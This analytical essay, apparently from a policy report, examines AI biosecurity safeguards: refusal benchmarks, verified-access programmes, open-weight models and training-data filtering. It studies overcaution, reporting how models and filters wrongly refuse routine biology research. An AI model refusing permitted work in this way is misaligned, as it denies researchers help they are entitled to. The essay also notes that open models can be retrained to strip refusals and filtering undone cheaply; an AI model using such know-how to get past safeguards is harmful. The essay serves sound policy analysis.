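The most cautious models, then, also blocked the largest number of harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* plays this down because the wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects. But 60 of the 144 harmless questions were deliberately chosen to be that close. They cover topics such as vaccines, epidemiology and laboratory safety, and under BioTIER's own rules a model should never refuse them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 harmless questions on average. If all of those were among the 60, it refused more than half of these questions, which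 a student or journalist might ask.

Claude models more often declined conceptual questions, while recent models from OpenAI and Google mostly declined practical ones. This probably explains some of the blocked harmless questions, because most questions near the boundary are conceptual.

A single subject, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered. It belongs to the most dangerous tier, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A filter can therefore block 95% of dangerous questions on average and still offer hardly any protection on one subject.

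### The same model a few weeks later

The first tests took place between April and July 2026. On 2 July, the team retested four leading models with the same questions and scoring.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

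Three of the four changed by at least 12 percentage points within weeks, while the model names stayed the same. A refusal rate can therefore go out of date well before a company releases its next model, and customers may not know that anything has changed.

Gemini's change is the most informative. In the first test, none of its refusals came from an external filter, but in July almost all of them did, so Google seems to have switched one on. The filter raised refusals of dangerous questions by 28 points, while the share of harmless questions answered changed by no more than about two. This suggests, more strongly than the comparison between companies does, that a developer can block more dangerous questions without blocking many more harmless ones. The evidence is still limited, because most of BioTIER's harmless questions are short and fairly easy to recognise as harmless.

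The four models together answered about 60% of the dangerous questions in July, but none of those answers came from Claude. If Claude refused, a user could still ask a competing model, as participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial probably did.

BioTIER counts a reply to a dangerous question as an answer if it appears to provide what the question asked for, even if the reply is wrong or useless. The results therefore set an upper limit on how much dangerous information a model reveals in the test. But they understate the risk from persistent users, because the test used single questions and made no attempt to get round the safeguards. GAO's investigators showed how much a persistent user can gain over a long conversation.

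Developers have begun to include BioTIER in their own reports. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions, the second-highest rate among the 13 models compared. Most of the models evidently answered more than a third of these questions.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: routine research and hidden hazards

Researchers at the biotechnology companies LatchBio and American Wetware approached the same problem from a working biologist's point of view. Their paper, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026), presents 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files, run programs and work through many steps.

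The team adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, including one that resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional tasks that look like research but contain a hazard that becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data. The team tried ten models in 16 combinations of model and supporting software, and ran each task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

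Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model began processing the task. For example, the filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly respond to vocabulary. A routine task that mentions a pathogen may trigger them, but a dangerous task in ordinary laboratory language does not. The audit of 21 models described earlier covered harmful requests in general and found almost no link between answering dangerous questions and blocking harmless ones. The link may be stronger here because both kinds of task use the language of biology and pass through the same few companies' filters.

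The filters blocked legitimate research more often than threats, but the team had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. The result shows that these filters miss well-hidden hazards and often react to harmless words. It doesn't show that they block harmless questions more often than dangerous ones when the questions are worded ordinarily. In BioTIER, where the dangerous questions stated their subject openly, every model named above except DeepSeek-V3.1 refused far more dangerous questions than harmless ones.

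In a second experiment, the team asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The team describes this as promising but preliminary, because the filters blocked so many tasks that few judgements remained.

In one set-up of the same experiment, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks when it had to look for danger, compared with 4% when it was simply given the work. The extra reasoning may have made it more likely to treat any task as dangerous, as well as slightly better at detecting real hazards.

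### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions on BioTIER but failed to get through about 44% of the routine tasks on BioSecBench-Refusal. SecureBio calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode", but in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's authors, says his "daily experience is one of frustration".

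Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as harmless. BioTIER's harmless tier contains general biology and introductory questions about risky subjects, while dual-use research sits in a separate tier that a model should refuse to the general public. BioSecBench-Refusal draws its routine tasks from published research, including dual-use work. If a chatbot declines a question about a standard virology method, BioTIER may score the refusal as correct, while BioSecBench-Refusal would score it as wrongly blocking a researcher.

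This also affects BioTIER's other score, because dual-use research makes up 149 of its 398 "dangerous" questions, or 37%. A model could refuse every question in the most dangerous tier and answer every one in the dual-use tier, as a verified biologist would want, and still score only 63%.

The test format probably adds to the difference. Each BioTIER test is a single question and reply, but an agent may read several files and take many steps, any of which can trigger a filter and end the task. If each step had a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, a 20-step task would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). A filter that seems almost perfect on single questions could still seriously hinder someone who uses an agent all day.

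Neither figure estimates how often real users are wrongly refused, because the authors chose the questions. BioTIER is more informative about students, patients and others with general questions, whom most models seldom refuse, while BioSecBench-Refusal is more informative about professional biologists, whom they often refuse. Neither tested Fable 5, whose filter has changed since.

The teams agree on more than their headlines suggest. Wintermute and colleagues warn that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that no single refusal rate is correct, and they would hold a public chatbot to a different standard from a platform for verified life scientists. Marshall and colleagues want verified researchers to get answers to the dual-use questions that a public chatbot should refuse. For those questions, a filter that checks only the wording can't give the right result to both groups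 at any threshold.

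## Deciding by who is asking: verified access for biologists

A company can ask users to prove who they are instead of relying on the wording of their questions. Wybitul (2025) proposes safeguards based on this idea in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but it could also help someone with a harmful aim, and the company can't tell from the question which of them is asking.

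Chatbots already respond to clues about the user, such as the subject of earlier messages or a claim to be a doctor. But the user writes all of that text, so a dishonest one can make it up. Wybitul wants companies to rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or a government certificate.

Such evidence would also help against someone who splits a harmful project into ordinary questions that a chatbot would answer for any student. A filter that is better at recognising disguised requests wouldn't catch these questions, because each one really is ordinary.

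### Matching answers to people

In Wybitul's framework, a company and its expert advisers sort knowledge into categories by risk, then decide what proof a user must provide for each. As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials that category requires. Wybitul illustrates this with three levels.

| Risk | Example | What the user must prove |
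|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic biology | Nothing |
| Moderate | Procedures for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Sorting the knowledge may be the hardest part. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or chemicals, but work on a dangerous microbe draws on many separate pieces of knowledge. The advisers would have to judge how often people use each piece for good and for harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But in biology, every piece may be needed for harmless work. BioTIER's middle tier, which is meant for verified researchers, is one attempt at this sorting.

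The system can reserve refusals for answers that the classifier marks as restricted with high confidence, and tell the user which verification would unlock them. In less certain cases, it can let the model write the answer, keep a fuller record and check the answer again before the user sees it.

Wybitul argues that verification can help, and cannot hurt, people whom chatbots now wrongly refuse. If a company asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, users can either accept the refusal or try to get the answer by being verified. This is true as long as the company doesn't start refusing more questions because verification is available. The effect on safety is less certain, since some malicious users will pass the checks.

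Requiring verification for questions that chatbots now answer freely is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who can get answers today without it. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. On a service with a billion queries a day, that is still 8.5 million, some of them from students and worried parents. However, a user has to get verified only once, whereas a filter can block the same biologist every day.

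### OpenAI's programmes

Wybitul's framework was only a proposal, but by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running simpler versions of it.

OpenAI has separate access routes for its ordinary models and for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for the ordinary models. Organisations apply for access and must provide verifiable evidence of the identity, workplace and authority of the person applying. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.

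The terms also make the organisation responsible for supervising its own staff. They cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders misusing access, and a named person who oversees the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary.

Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models may answer dual-use questions in more detail for selected institutions with service agreements. The models still block help with weapons and other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

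OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that access was reserved for organisations working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI also pays for access for some developers and government partners who work on diagnostics, vaccines and early warning of outbreaks.

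### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic took longer to offer biologists its strongest models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In late August, when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced discounts and credits for researchers, those in biology and chemistry still had to use the weaker Opus models.

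The improvement to Fable's filter that month did little for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the 85% reduction applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, while questions about research and development still went to Opus.

Anthropic introduced professional access with Mythos 5.1, through a Life Sciences Verification Program it developed with the US government. The programme relaxes the biology safeguards enough to allow professional research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. The first participants were US organisations. Life scientists can now apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

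Both companies' programmes lack the cheap middle level that Wybitul proposed. They mostly treat a biologist either as an ordinary member of the public or as part of an approved organisation. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It proves nothing about a person's purpose, but it deters some people and gives investigators a record if something goes wrong.

### How verification changes the errors

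In the earlier example of a million biology questions, a filter stopped an average of 9.5 of the ten malicious questions and wrongly blocked about 5,000 legitimate ones. The table uses invented percentages to show what might happen if verified users could get answers to the blocked questions.

| Who gets verified | Blocked legitimate questions unlocked | Blocked malicious questions unlocked | Legitimate still blocked | Malicious still stopped, of 10 |
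|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 5,000 | 9.5 |
| Large institutions | 20% | 2% | 4,000 | 9.3 |
| Most working biologists | 80% | 10% | 1,000 | 8.6 |
| Almost anyone who applies | 95% | 50% | 250 | 4.8 |

If a company extends access from large institutions to most working biologists, its chatbot answers 3,000 more legitimate questions and less than one more malicious question. If the company then relaxes the checks until almost anyone passes, the chatbot answers only 750 more legitimate questions and nearly four more malicious ones. With these figures, a company should try hard to include ordinary academics but still turn some applicants away.

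The figures probably overstate how much verified users could misuse their access, because the real programmes still block help with weapons. But they are also calculated as if all malicious questions were equally dangerous. Someone who passes a check meant for biologists may really be a biologist, with a laboratory and the manual skills that most novices in the Active Site trial lacked. Such a person could do more with a chatbot's help than a novice could, despite needing less of it.

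### The researchers who hid their location and purpose

In 2026, Anthropic cut off several researchers' access to Claude because their work resembled research on biological weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a September New York Times report, they had concealed their locations and the purpose of their work. One had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal for genetic research on a virus. That research could have had a legitimate scientific purpose, and Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the researchers' aims were benign.

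Anthropic acted on the combination of sensitive research and concealment. Concealment is suspicious, but honest researchers can have reasons for it too. Someone in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use it, and someone whose legitimate questions keep triggering a filter may describe the work vaguely to get an answer.

Suppose 1,000 honest virologists and one malicious one live in places where Claude is unavailable. If 200 of the honest ones and the malicious one hide their location, about one in 200 of the people hiding it is malicious. If 20 of those 200 and the malicious one also hide their purpose, the share rises to about one in 20. Each sign makes it much more likely that a person who shows it is malicious, but most people who show both are still honest.

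Cutting off these users can still be reasonable. They had broken the rules on where people may use Claude. If Anthropic was wrong to close their accounts, some legitimate research lost a useful tool, but wrongly leaving the accounts open might have helped to make a weapon.

A good access programme would let honest virologists everywhere apply openly. Fewer of them would then have a reason to hide, so concealment would be stronger grounds for suspicion. But the first participants in Anthropic's programme were all US organisations, so it did not yet give most of the world's virologists that option.

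### Researchers without an institution behind them

Many biologists can't easily use a programme designed for organisations. Several describe the problem in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, and so can't apply for trusted access. The filter had blocked the virologist's basic question about the acidity of infected cells. A doctoral student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, says they can't use ChatGPT for half of their work.

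The person who started the discussion worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries that already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies. A chatbot could reduce that disadvantage, but may increase it if only well-funded institutions have full access.

The complaints don't show how common the problem is, because people who have no trouble with a filter rarely start a thread about it. But they describe a gap in the rules. A university with a compliance office can probably easily arrange the oversight that OpenAI's terms require, but a laboratory of three people may have nobody to do it.

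Government policy can also exclude people. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, an earlier version, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. Anthropic then said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, which better addresses the geographical part of the objection but doesn't help people whose institution won't apply or can't pay.

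Wybitul foresees that certificates available only in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that companies work with regional authorities and review individual cases by hand in the meantime. The doctoral student on the forum proposes checking individuals yearly through a background check, proof of work in the field, a search for publications and a questionnaire. The student admits that the background check would be easier for US citizens.

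Another solution could borrow from Anthropic's discount plan for scientists, in which the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution verifies their status and can then add the lab's other researchers. The plan does not unlock restricted biology, but the same method could be used to do so. A company would check one established scientist, who would vouch for a handful of people they see every day. This would include many small university laboratories without admitting everyone who applies, but independent researchers would still need another route.

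### Credentials and intent

A verified biologist may still intend harm. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check of identity, employment or expertise.

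Verification can still reduce the risk, because most people who might misuse a chatbot don't work in a biodefence laboratory. It excludes people who can't get credentials and discourages some who can, since they would have to ask under their own names. Because an approved organisation may employ someone dangerous, OpenAI also requires internal oversight and continues to monitor use. A supervisor who knows a laboratory's projects can recognise an unrelated question more easily than an outside company can.

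This depends on the organisation reporting what it finds. A laboratory that tells OpenAI about a suspicious employee risks losing access for its other staff, so it may prefer to deal with the matter quietly. OpenAI's contract treats failure to report as a breach, but OpenAI can enforce that only if it learns about the incident some other way. A promise not to suspend a whole institution that reports promptly could make reports more likely.

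Verification is also weak against someone who uses another person's account. Wybitul's system checks whether an account has permission, which a stolen or shared login would have. Unusual activity might reveal the intruder, so even a programme with strict entry checks needs to monitor accounts afterwards.

### What verification reveals about users

A system that checks who is asking creates a record linking real people to sensitive questions. A leak could expose unpublished research or reveal who works with dangerous microbes. Researchers might also avoid asking about controversial subjects if they thought an employer or government could read their questions.

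Identity checks on individuals reveal even more. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that under a revised policy for consumers, Anthropic may store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the user's face. The policy does not apply to business customers. Letting individual biologists apply for verified access would help those without an institution, but could mean collecting this kind of data from them.

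Some people will consider that a fair exchange, and nobody has to accept it to ask basic questions. A company can limit the damage from a leak by deleting documents after checking them and storing identities separately from conversations. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools like Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Such tools can't remove the conflict completely, because investigators who want to trace a dangerous project need to know who asked the questions.

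Anthropic is trying to reduce this conflict for business customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations on its own cloud systems, where automated monitoring checks them. If something needs human review, the customer reviews it by default, not Anthropic. This protects confidential research, which the customer can probably understand better than Anthropic can. But if the customer has a harmful aim, the automated monitoring may be the only independent check.

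The usual 30-day limit on stored data is also a compromise. It reduces how much a leak can reveal, but a harmful project can take many months, so the user's early questions may have been deleted by the time a later one raises suspicion.

### Turning to another chatbot

A researcher who can't get verified may use a different chatbot. One vaccine researcher did this after the Nigerian government called for a vaccine against a dangerous virus that was spreading in the country. The researcher wanted to know how the virus's genetic diversity should affect the vaccine's design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help, while the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave much more help. The researcher used it to design components of a vaccine and prepared to test them.

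The researcher supports safeguards against biological misuse, but asks what a refusal achieves if another model answers the same question. In this case, it seems to have achieved very little, because the work continued and OpenAI and Anthropic lost the chance to monitor it. The researcher may also have got worse advice from DeepSeek than an unrestricted version of ChatGPT or Claude would have given. Only the laboratory tests can show whether the design is any good.

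Verified access is a partial solution for researchers like this one. If ChatGPT had offered a quick check and then answered, the researcher would have had less reason to leave. Some biologists on OpenAI's forum also say they are switching to competitors or considering it. A programme that is too hard to join loses the honest users it was designed to keep, and any protection that monitoring them would have provided.

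It is a much weaker answer to malicious users, who can also switch. Verification then protects people only to the extent that the restricted model is more useful for causing harm than the best model available without checks. That difference may be large for the newest models, which help with difficult research far more than older ones could, but it shrinks as less restricted models improve. Governments could require every company to apply similar checks, which would at least prevent users from choosing a chatbot for its weak safeguards. Wybitul suggests that access controls would give regulators a more precise tool than blanket restrictions. But these checks work only while a company controls who can use its model.

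## Leaving dangerous material out of training, and models anyone can download

Identity checks, filters and account bans depend on a company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine or a rented server without the filter. The developer has no account to suspend and never sees the conversation. The downloaded model still has the refusals it learned in training, but the user can alter it to remove them.

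Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, when Anthropic retrained Fable's filter, the change reached every user.

The same freedom has benefits. A hospital can keep patients' questions on its own machines, researchers can examine how the model works, and nobody has to depend on a handful of companies.

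### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones, whose files stay with the company. If they were years behind, people could do little of consequence with them. SecureBio puts the lag at around four months. Epoch AI found the same average for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one when it was no longer clearly worse. Requiring it to score higher raised the lag to six months.

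Other estimates vary with the test. On 70 narrow computer-security tasks, AISI found lags of four and five months for two leading open-weight models in 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private results are probably the better guide. Epoch acknowledges that such tuning could make its figure too low, as could closed companies holding back some of their best models.

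How the Chinese model Kimi K3 compares with its rivals depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

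None of these estimates is specific to biology, but open-weight models clearly contain a lot of biological knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 of them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All scored between 48% and 61%, while the closed models in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial averaged about 41% in 2025. The two studies may not have used identical questions, but it now seems possible to download a model with the knowledge that worried people in 2025.

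### What a few months are worth

Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons. It did so in May, with Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch's index of general ability. An open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released two months later scores 146, which is about the same given the uncertainty. The two may differ in biology, which the index does not measure separately. But if Anthropic's concern was justified, its safeguards may have delayed public access to that level of help by only a few months.

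SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model, answered 95% of BioTIER's dangerous questions. Adding five more models raised the share only to 97.5%, so an attacker would gain little by trying several.

SecureBio's conclusion seems right for a technically able person who wants help that an open-weight model can already give. It is too pessimistic about people who use whatever is most convenient. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her, although less restricted models were already available. Safeguards on the newest closed models also give defenders time. A software company can repair many weaknesses in six months, but few vaccines could go from design to approval in that time.

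Developers of open-weight models often judge a release by what it adds beyond the models people can already download. Reflection AI judged its model Beam this way. In one of its tests, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

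Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the test had no group working without a chatbot, so it could not measure uplift. Judging each release against the last is also weak, because each new model can be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, yet the total increase after ten releases may be large.

### Screening the training text

A developer can't control an open-weight model after releasing it, but can limit what it learns beforehand. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing dual-use biology from the pretraining text.

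The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models had the same design and differed in their training data and safeguards. The team screened the documents in up to three steps:

1. A language model extracted a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology.
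2. A program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The stricter version skipped the third step and removed every document the word list flagged. That was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised material. The looser version added the classifier only in the final stage, so it removed about 5% of the documents there. Screening took less than 1% as much computing as training.

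The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage, which suggests that the word list alone removes a lot of harmless science. Even a good classifier has to keep or drop a whole document, though a long, useful paper may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, propose filtering individual tokens instead.

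### What the models lost and kept

O'Brien and colleagues tested for proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to biological threats that are not hazardous in themselves. On the standard multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also created a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately.

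The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though some safeguards added after pretraining lowered scores further.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the general-knowledge tests left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap with the removed material. The results therefore don't show how well a filtered model could explain a virus to a patient or a vaccine to a worried parent, the users most likely to notice the missing material.

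Filtering removes knowledge but does little to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because neither requires precise facts. Filtering would probably not have prevented the kind of encouragement that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe.

The team also tried adding documents with false information about dual-use biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

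### How long the ignorance lasts

Safeguards added after pretraining mostly suppress knowledge that the model still has, and a few hundred steps of further training can bring it back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the removed subject, more than ten times what the earlier methods withstood. Training on unrelated text, which businesses do for ordinary reasons, did not restore the knowledge either.

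The protection is modest in absolute terms, because 300 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the resources for a little further training could do much more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The research datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were already available. The filtering is therefore "tamper-resistant", as the title of the 2025 paper describes it, only in comparison with weaker safeguards.

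Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of ordinary text. They trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, enlarging the filtered model improved its predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much as enlarging the unfiltered model did, but 99% as much for other proteins.

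This supports the claim that filtering can be selective, and suggests that it may work better in larger models. However, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost performance on the language-modelling task. The team also needed less than $80 of computing to restore performance on the tasks it retested, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The trends are less certain because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and data. The team also measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

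### Ignorant models can still read

A more basic limit of filtering is that chatbots that search may still be able to use information left out of their training. O'Brien and colleagues created a question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, then tested the models with and without the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is attractive because it leaves a model's general reading ability intact. But that ability also lets the model use whatever text it receives, and a chatbot with retrieval receives new text all the time. If a dangerous document is on the open web, leaving it out of training may only mean that the model has to look it up. Filtering can therefore protect information that is hard to find much better than information that is merely scattered or difficult to understand.

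O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the material, a person can find it too, so the model probably adds little. The Scale AI and SecureBio trial gives mixed evidence for this. Chatbots helped novices far more than search alone did on most tasks, but not on the task where everyone received the relevant paper.

The questions in the test with abstracts were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can pick an answer out of a short passage. The test didn't measure whether the model could choose the right papers, notice that one of them was wrong or work out why an experiment had failed. Those tasks depend on background knowledge, which filtering removes, so a filtered chatbot with a search tool may be a much worse adviser than the scores with abstracts suggest.

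Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining, covers part of the gap by disrupting the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with it failed the questions even when the abstract contained the answer. But the safeguard wore off quickly under ordinary further training, and no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. Circuit breaking would also frustrate a doctor who wanted help with a legitimate paper on the same subject.

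A closed model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of its model, keep it in a separate database and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. The company would still have to control web searches, or the model could find some of the same material online.

Open-weight developers have been slow to adopt this kind of filtering. For Beam, released in November 2026, Reflection removed duplicates, sexually explicit material and personal data from the training text, but postponed filters for individual harms until future models.

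### Restricting the data at the source

If filtering remains effective only while the removed data is scarce, someone has to keep that data scarce. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. One of them, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, has become the proposal's public advocate. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of controlling such data.

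*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels for pathogen data, based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which stays open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect |
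| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | What could make a virus more dangerous to people than its known natural forms |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that 1% of biological data would be restricted. The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can recall what is already online. Approved scientists would study the most sensitive data by sending their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that releases only results that pass a check. Health researchers already study patients' records this way.

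The proposal targets specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or proteins. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that Pannu told Axios the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers of biological models already leave out data on dangerous viruses, but others can download the models and add the data back, a gap the proposal is meant to close. It would change little for someone who asks a chatbot to explain a published method, since papers and textbooks would stay open. It would matter more if chatbots began operating biological models for users.

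Its main scientific assumption is that a model needs data about a particular kind of virus to become good at predicting it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this needs more testing, and that some models predict how well viruses will survive and spread without being trained on the kinds of data the researchers consider riskiest. Results from Maiwald and colleagues partly support the assumption. Their filtered models lost ability mainly on the virus families left out of training and did not make up for it by generalising from other families, but part of the lost ability could return without the withheld data.

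The harm to open science would be limited to a small field, but could be serious there. Scientists would have to apply for data they can now download, and training a large model inside a secure system may require special computers. Researchers could not take a model trained on the most hazardous data out of that system, so others could not freely inspect it or build on it. As with verified access to chatbots, small laboratories and those in poorer countries would probably find the paperwork hardest. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the rules would also help open science, because developers could release other models with less worry and would get better-organised data.

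Outbreaks are the hardest case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is a University of Virginia commentary on how the rules would have worked in the first days of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But researchers may need to share data across borders to recognise the outbreak in the first place. An exemption that depends on an official declaration could come too late, so the rules would have to let scientists share data on a suspected outbreak immediately and decide the data's restriction level afterwards.
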